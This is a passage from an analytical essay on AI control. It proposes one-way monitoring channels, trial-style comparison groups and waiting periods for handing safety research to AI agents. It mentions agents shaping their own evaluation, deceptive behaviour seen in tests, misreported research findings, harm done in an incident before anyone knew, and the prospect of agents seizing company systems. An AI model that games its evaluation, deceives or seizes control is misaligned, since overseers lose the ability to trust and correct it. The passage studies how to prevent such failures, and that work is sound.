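Lu and Bengio propose a one-way channel that sends a monitor a copy of everything the agent does. The monitor never questions the agent, changes its inputs or writes anything the agent can read, and it reports separately to a person or an outside control. Lu and Bengio would combine several kinds of evidence, such as the agent's actions, the state of the surrounding systems and complaints from people, so that one false record would not be enough to mislead investigators.

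The example has an extra difficulty because the agents are researching whether AI systems are safe. Their conclusions could end up in the predictor's training data, the reviewers' methods or the tests for the next generation of agents, in which case the company would be letting the agents influence their own evaluation. It could avoid this by keeping the agents' unchecked findings out of all three, but that would make the handoff less valuable, since those are some of the places where good alignment research would be most useful.

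### Verdicts that change what they predict

Acting on a verdict can make it wrong. Suppose the agents in the example have a 97% chance of working safely if reviewers inspect their reports and an 80% chance if nobody does, and the company will stop inspecting if the verdict is at least 90%. If the predictor returns 90% or more, the company stops inspecting and the true chance is 80%. If it returns less, the company keeps inspecting and the true chance is 97%, so no verdict can be accurate.

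When several answers would each come true, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing between them without regard to the consequences, for example by taking the one that commits least about the future. In the invented case, no answer would come true. The company can instead ask two questions, one for each level of inspection. Then 97% and 80% can both be correct, and the verdict would apply to a stated amount of supervision, much as a drug's label applies to a dose.

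If the company inspects less because the predictor approved the agents, it will find fewer errors, and managers may take this as proof that the predictor was right. The comparison group protects against this only if reviewers inspect the same share of reports from both groups, whatever the verdict.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The man on the gym waiting list immediately asked the agent to reverse what it had done, but it could not restore the other customer's place. The harm was small, but no trigger could have helped, because the damage was done before anyone knew about it. Tazverik patients who developed a blood cancer after stopping the drug were in a similar position. If a harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh all the benefits of early release.

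The most serious harm in the example would probably develop slowly. An agent could wrongly report that a training method removes hidden flaws, the company could use the method on its next large model, and that model could then help design others. The harm becomes hard to reverse once the company uses the report in training, which is why the rule requires a reviewer to clear it first. Reviewers would still miss some errors.

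Greenblatt notes that a mistaken handoff would be easier to recover from if the agents were weak, though he does not consider this a promising hope. The seven conditions are therefore best suited to handoffs where the worst likely result is bad research. If agents might instead take control of the company's systems, a trial would reveal this too late, so the company would need strong evidence before any release that they won't.

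### Models that change faster than studies end

Confirmatory trials of cancer drugs take years. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. At that pace, a 31-week study could end after the agents it tested had been replaced several times.

Waiting periods would give a study some time. Amodei has proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. His proposal and Anthropic's 14-day experiment both concern research on capability, but the same lengths of time can be applied to the example. The table assumes that the researchers finish ten tasks a week, that the agents finish ten times as many, and that the agents' results are independent, so the real limits would be worse.

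| Length of study | Researchers' tasks | Agents' tasks | Excess of serious errors it could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 20 | 200 | About 20 points |
| 60 days | 86 | 860 | About 9.5 points |
| 90 days | 129 | 1,290 | About 8 points |
| 31 weeks | 311 | 3,110 | 5 points |

In two weeks, the company could detect agents that made errors three times as often as its researchers, but it would miss most smaller differences. The result would still be useful, and a company with only a month's lead over a rival might have to settle for a two-week test. A ninety-day test would be meaningful, though weaker than the one the company had promised.

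To keep up with new models, the company could add and drop versions of its agents, as RECOVERY did with treatments. The researchers would keep doing their tasks throughout, as the single comparison group. Each new version would start under full checking and get its own verdict. Because the tasks would change over time, reviewers would compare each version's reports with the researchers' reports from the same weeks.

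The company could also keep using older, tested agents for its most sensitive research until newer ones have been tested. This fits Greenblatt's preference for handing over to agents no more capable than the work requires. Safety doesn't steadily improve or decline from one version to the next, though. In the Anthropic incidents, the newer Claude model was the one that stopped. At OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than the model before it.
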